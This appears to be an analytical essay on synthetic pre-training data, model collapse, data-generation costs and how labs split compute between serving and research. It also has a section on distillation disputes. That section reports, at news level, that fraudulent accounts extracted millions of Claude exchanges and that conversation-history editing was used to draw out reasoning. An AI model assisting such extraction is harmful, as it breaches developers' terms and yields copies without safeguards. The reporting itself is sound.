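The gains from synthetic data can be large, but they depend on the kind of synthetic text and how much ordinary text the developer mixes in. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports results from over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When the supply of text was large enough, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text needed five to ten times less training to reach the same loss as models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text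 alone was no faster than training on web text. Training on newly written "textbooks" alone gave notably worse results, and small training runs did best when textbooks made up less than 5% of the mixture.

Niklaus and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests. Training on the best collection of ordinary web text gave an average of 13.77.

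| Rephrased as | Synthetic text alone | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Of eight rephrasing prompts from earlier work, only one produced clearly better training data than the best web text, and five produced worse. Even the successful formats lowered scores on some tests of common sense, while raising them on factual knowledge and reading.

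The two groups disagree about how much of the training mixture should be synthetic. Kang and colleagues found that about 30% was best for rephrased text, although their finer search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. Niklaus and colleagues found gains with synthetic shares from 10% to 90%, peaking between 60% and 80%. They probably disagree partly because they used different measures. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary text, which favors training on ordinary text. Niklaus and colleagues used tests, and they warn that some of the gain may come from training text that resembles the test format.

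Two studies found that a bigger generator doesn't necessarily produce better training data. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter generator beat a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes worse. Niklaus and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger generator leveled off at around one billion parameters for most prompts.

Variety in synthetic training data seems to matter more than consistent formatting. When Niklaus and colleagues asked two small models to write math problems with solutions, Qwen3 followed the format every time, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions. SmolLM2's text still made better training data, perhaps because Qwen3 kept repeating the same openings. A filter that required complete solutions would have removed almost a third of SmolLM2's text.

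### Counting the cost of generation

A fivefold training speedup is worth less if generating the data takes a lot of computation. Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter generator. If each source page is as long as its rewritten version, the generator reads one token for each token it writes, which takes 2 × 7 billion × 2, or 28 billion FLOP per synthetic token. If a third of the training text is synthetic, that adds 9.3 billion FLOP per training token, compared with about 6 billion to train a 1-billion-parameter model on that token, at 6 FLOP per parameter.

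| Model being trained | Speedup without generation costs | With generation costs | If generation is three times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 5–10 | 2.0–3.9 | 3.3–6.6 |
| 70 billion parameters | 5–10 (assumed) | 4.9–9.8 | 5.0–9.9 |

Cheaper generation raises the net gain by about two-thirds for the small model and by less than 2% for the large one, because training the large model costs far more than generating its data. The second row is hypothetical because Kang and colleagues didn't train models that large. Their fitted curves suggest that bigger models tolerate less synthetic text.

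A developer can also use the same data for several models, or download data that someone else paid to generate. Niklaus and colleagues released their dataset, so a small lab can train on its 486 billion rephrased tokens without generating them itself.

Some smaller companies already use much more than that. Datology AI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes a 20-trillion-token collection for Arcee AI's Trinity models, more than half of it synthetic. Datology AI, which sells data preparation, reports that training on its synthetic data is up to 7.7 times as fast as training on open web data. That is a vendor's best case, but it falls within Kang and colleagues' range.

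### What happens when models keep training on model outputs?

If each model trains only on text from the one before, the text can become less varied and less accurate, which researchers call *model collapse*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes it to three kinds of error: a finite sample misses some of what the model could have written, the next model can't represent the sample perfectly, and its training doesn't find the best parameters.

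Sampling error alone can remove rare topics from the training data. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. Even if every model copies the frequencies in its training text perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the first batch never mentions the disease, and later models then can't recover it. By the tenth batch, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%.

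Keeping human-written text in the training data reduces the risk of model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites theoretical work in which a substantial share of the data must be real at every round of training. Another common approach is to add each round's output to the earlier data instead of replacing that data. In one version, the error stopped growing, but other researchers argue that accumulating data only delays collapse.

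Checking the outputs can also help. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows for linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model, that verified synthetic data can improve retraining, depending on the amount of data, how strict the checker is and whether it is biased. A checker that consistently prefers one kind of wrong answer would pass that error on to every later model. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset worked much better than unfiltered synthetic data, and sometimes better than a full human-written dataset.

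Kang and colleagues' results suggest that some warnings about model collapse were too broad. Earlier experiments with a 124-million-parameter model had found harm from as little as 1% synthetic data. Kang and colleagues saw no such harm from rephrased text, though their textbook mixtures did show some of the predicted problems. Rephrased text starts from a human-written page, so it can keep information that the generator wouldn't have produced by itself. But Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of training on synthetic data, so their results don't rule out damage over many generations.

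### Who has the best source?

For hard problems, the strongest model can be the cheapest source even if each of its tokens costs more. The cost per kept token is the price per generated token divided by the share kept. In this invented example, a frontier model costs $5 per million tokens and a small one costs 50 cents:

| Problems | Frontier model's success rate | Small model's success rate | Cost per million kept, frontier | Cost per million kept, small |
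|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 90% | $5.56 | $0.56 |
| Hard | 20% | 1% | $25 | $50 |

A frontier developer generates training data at cost and can use models it hasn't released. A smaller developer that buys model outputs pays the seller's price, which may not fall when the seller's costs do. It may also lack permission to train a competing model on those outputs. Using open-weight models to generate the data avoids the seller's markup, and their licenses often allow training competing models, so techniques that make open models cheaper to run also reduce the cost of producing training data with them.

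Training on verified solutions can advance the frontier, though distilling a weaker teacher normally won't. If the best model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, its developer can check the attempts, keep the correct solutions, and train the next model on them to solve such problems more reliably. Cheaper inference lets the developer do this for more problems, including harder ones.

### Disputes over training on a rival's outputs

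In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that frontier developers routinely use on their own models, but said these companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions to copy abilities that cost far more to develop independently. It also warned that the copies were unlikely to keep its safeguards. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

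The US government made similar claims in September, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The Chinese Embassy in Washington had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander" (PC Gamer) and said that Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously (TechRadar).

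Critics accuse the American side of a double standard. Klaassen's *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (2026) notes that the Justice Department defended training on copyrighted text as fair use only about a week before the September advisory. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, adds that distillation is not illegal. Using fake accounts and stolen payment cards to do it, which Anthropic also alleges, may still be unlawful.

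It is also unclear how much the accused companies gained. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the published figures don't measure how important distillation is to China's AI sector.

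The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation would contain 32 billion tokens if they averaged 2,000 tokens each. In a later report, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). At the same average, those would contain about 300 billion tokens. Either amount is small for pre-training but could matter a great deal in later stages of training. For comparison, Hugging Face reports that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, generated 500 billion reasoning tokens for its GLM-4.5 models.

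Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that distillation isn't the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving an existing base model much more reinforcement learning, which requires tasks and infrastructure that a company can't simply copy from a rival model's answers. Z.ai also releases models soon after finishing them, while American companies often wait months.

Later reporting suggests that distillation still matters to Z.ai. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who attributed delays to Z.ai's next flagship model partly to better safeguards against distillation. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai relies on its own reinforcement learning but uses a stronger model's outputs to prepare for it.

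Anthropic has since stopped users from editing conversation history in ways that helped them extract Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Such measures work less well against companies that buy other people's conversations. Lawfare describes a gray market where resellers of access to American models can also supply their customers' logs as training data. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this practice harder to stop than direct attacks, presumably because the requests come from ordinary customers.

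## Where does the computing power saved on serving customers go?

Some of the saved computing power goes to research and some to serving more customers. The split depends mainly on how fast demand grows. A company that both trains and serves models can therefore use the savings from more efficient inference to build a stronger model, even if the efficiency technique has no use in training. Anthropic's accounts for 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern but don't prove it.

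### From serving to research

Suppose a developer has 100 chips and uses 30 to answer customers and 70 for research, which here includes training runs, experiments and generating training data. If a new technique lets 15 chips answer the same customers, the developer can move the other 15 to research.

The saving can also fund research. If the developer keeps its prices the same, it earns more profit on each answer and can spend that profit on more chips. This works even if the serving chips are unsuitable for training, but only if the developer can buy or rent others.

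### How developers divide their computing power

The most recent detailed accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with US regulators on October 26 before a planned public share sale. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the compute spending went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

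Epoch AI published a similar breakdown of three developers' spending in 2025. The last column of the table below shows how much more research compute each could buy if it halved its serving costs and spent the savings on research.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Serving as a share of the two | Possible gain in research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | 33% |
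| MiniMax, first nine months | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | 13% |
| Z.ai, first half | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | 2% |

The same technique would have done far more for Anthropic's research than for Z.ai's, because Z.ai spent so little on serving.

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the detailed documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports. It took a reported gross margin of 40% to mean that the other 60% of revenue paid for inference, so its inference figure is too high if that 60% also covered other costs of sales.

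Some serving may also run on chips that don't appear in a developer's own accounts. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting this work would add roughly 25% to either developer's compute. If serving takes 30% of the compute a developer pays for, adding this 25% would raise serving's share of the total to 44%.

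In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its use of research compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its chief executive had just called for a coordinated slowdown, and the company described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). For one week in July, safety work took about 6% of research compute and AI-driven research about 12% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). These are shares of research compute, so they don't show how much compute went to customers. If research took two-thirds of all compute, they would be about 4% and 8% of the total.

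A split between "training" and "inference" would be different again, because research includes a lot of inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes categories that outsiders could use to check whether a company had slowed its research. The paper separates serving customers from internal inference, which includes rollouts, evaluations and the company's own coding agents. It also marks customer requests that the company later trains on, since the same computation then contributes to both serving and training. In the paper's hypothetical example, about a fifth of compute serves customers, 64% goes to research on capabilities and 7% is idle.

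Dean and Larsen count chip-hours, while Epoch AI's breakdown and the S-1 count dollars. A chip rented at a high price counts for more in dollars than an identical chip rented cheaply.

### A worked example

The number of chips a developer needs for serving depends on both demand and efficiency:

serving chips needed = old serving chips × growth in demand ÷ gain in efficiency

The next table shows what happens when serving becomes twice as efficient and the developer's total number of chips stays the same.

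| Serving's share before | Demand | Serving's share after | Research's share after | Change in research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | unchanged | 15% | 85% | +21% |
| 30% | doubles | 30% | 70% | none |
| 30% | triples | 45% | 55% | −21% |
| 60% | unchanged | 30% | 70% | +75% |
| 60% | doubles | 60% | 40% | none |

If demand doubles, the technique frees no chips, but it lets the developer meet the extra demand without taking chips from research. Without it, the developer in the second row would have needed 60% of its chips for serving, leaving 40% for research instead of 70%. To keep 70% for research, it would have had to turn customers away.

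The share of compute a developer uses for serving also limits the gain. Even if serving required no compute, a developer that now uses 30% of its compute for serving could increase its research compute by only 43%, while one that uses 60% could increase it by 150%. Inference-side savings therefore help research most at companies with heavy traffic and comparatively small research compute budgets.

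A 21% gain is modest compared with the largest developers' growth. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. At Anthropic's fourfold rate, total compute spending rises by 21% in about seven weeks.

The technique can also save chips within research, which the example leaves out. If 20 of the 70 research chips generate rollouts and synthetic data, and the technique works equally well there, 10 chips can do the same work. The developer keeps the 10 chips saved even if customer demand doubles.

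### Did Anthropic's savings go to research?

Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic spent 60 cents on serving compute for every dollar of revenue in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it spent at most 18 cents. At the old rate, serving would have cost about $9.8 billion, more than the company's whole compute bill for those six months. It cost less than $3 billion, which left about $6 billion for research and any other uses. Research compute cost $4.1 billion in all of 2025.

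One would expect this if savings on serving had helped pay for research, but there are other explanations. Anthropic may have earned more per token by selling more expensive models. Sales through cloud partners can also bring in revenue without adding to Anthropic's own compute bill. The two serving figures also come from different accounts, so part of the fall may not be real.

Anthropic could also have paid for the research with investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

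By comparison, if serving took 30% of the half-year bill, halving its cost would have saved about $1.3 billion. At the earlier H100 price of $2.74 an hour, that would pay for about seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than one such run. But $1.3 billion is only about 1% of Anthropic's cash.

Chips seem harder for Anthropic to get than money. Epoch AI reported in May that supply was tight and that the price of chip time had risen by about 30% that year. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, about half of it under short-term commitments. The company said this short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). A technique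 that frees chips immediately is therefore worth more to Anthropic than the average price of those chips suggests. A smaller developer with less cash may care more about saving money.

### When demand absorbs the saving

Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third. If usage grew as fast as revenue and continued at that rate, it would double in about five and a half months. By then, a technique that doubled the efficiency of serving would leave the company needing as many chips to serve customers as it did at the start. Revenue is only a rough guide to usage, and if prices were falling, usage grew faster than revenue.

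Serving customers can also take up the saved chips right away if a developer has been limiting how much its customers can use. An extra chip used for serving then earns money immediately, while one used for research may or may not lead to a better model later. A company under pressure to show profits might therefore use the chips for serving.

Compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. Any savings on serving were therefore too small to stop the total compute bill from growing faster than revenue. Serving didn't necessarily become less efficient, because the total also includes research and the expensive short-term contracts.

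### When customers get the saving

Competition may force a developer to lower its prices as its costs fall. The lower prices attract more use, which economists call a rebound effect. In this example, the price and computation per token both fall by half, and the developer starts with 30 chips for serving.

| Usage after the price cut | Chips needed for serving | Revenue compared with before |
|---|---|---|
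| 1.4 times as high | 21 | 70% |
| 2 times as high | 30 | 100% |
| 3 times as high | 45 | 150% |

A developer that passes the whole saving on to customers gets either spare chips or more revenue, but not both. If usage rises by less than the price falls, it frees nine chips but earns less. If usage triples, it earns more but needs 15 more chips for serving, which it has to buy or take from research. It can both free chips and widen its margin only if it keeps part of the saving.

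In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst argues that Anthropic can withstand falling inference prices if usage grows faster than the price per token declines. That would be good for revenue, but more efficient serving would also free the fewest chips in this case.

### Chips and contracts

DeepSeek moved chips between serving and research every night in 2025, so doing this is practical at least some of the time. But not every serving chip suits every kind of research. A small cluster near customers may lack the fast connections that pre-training needs, though it could still generate rollouts or synthetic data.

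Chips that belong to a cloud partner are harder for an AI developer to reassign. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, OpenAI earns some of the revenue but doesn't control the machines. If a new technique makes those machines more efficient, Microsoft decides how to use the spare capacity.

Long contracts can encourage a developer to put freed chips into research. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company has to honor such commitments while its customers can leave at any time. Since Anthropic pays for these chips whether or not customers need them, it loses no money by using spare ones for research. With short-term contracts, it can instead let them expire and keep the cash.

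An agreement to slow AI development could stop companies from moving the saved compute into capabilities research. In another of Dean and Larsen's invented examples, a company under such an agreement limits this research to 20% of its compute and uses 51% to serve customers. If the research had already reached its limit, the 15 chips in the earlier example would have to go to customers, safety work or some other permitted use. But more efficient inference would still let research agents produce more within the same limit, so a cap on chip time would only partly limit research. IFP, a policy think tank, proposes incentives to move resources out of automated AI research that poses severe risks and into inference, new applications or making the research safer.

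### Local users and hosting providers

Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no training budget to put the savings into. If a new technique doubles the speed of a model on a desktop machine, the owner gets faster answers, runs more agents or uses less electricity. The owner could use the spare computing time to adapt a small model, but few people run a model at home for that purpose.

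A hosting provider saves much more in total, but it doesn't train models either. It can keep the saving as profit, serve more customers with the same chips or lower its prices. Because hosting providers compete largely on price, much of the saving is likely to go to customers. The developer that trained the open-weight model may receive nothing unless it also sells access to the model.

If a provider needs fewer chips and gives up some of its rented capacity, a frontier developer can rent that capacity instead. Companies already rent compute from each other on a very large scale. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A provider's savings could therefore support a frontier developer's research, although the developer would have to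 pay the market price for the chips.
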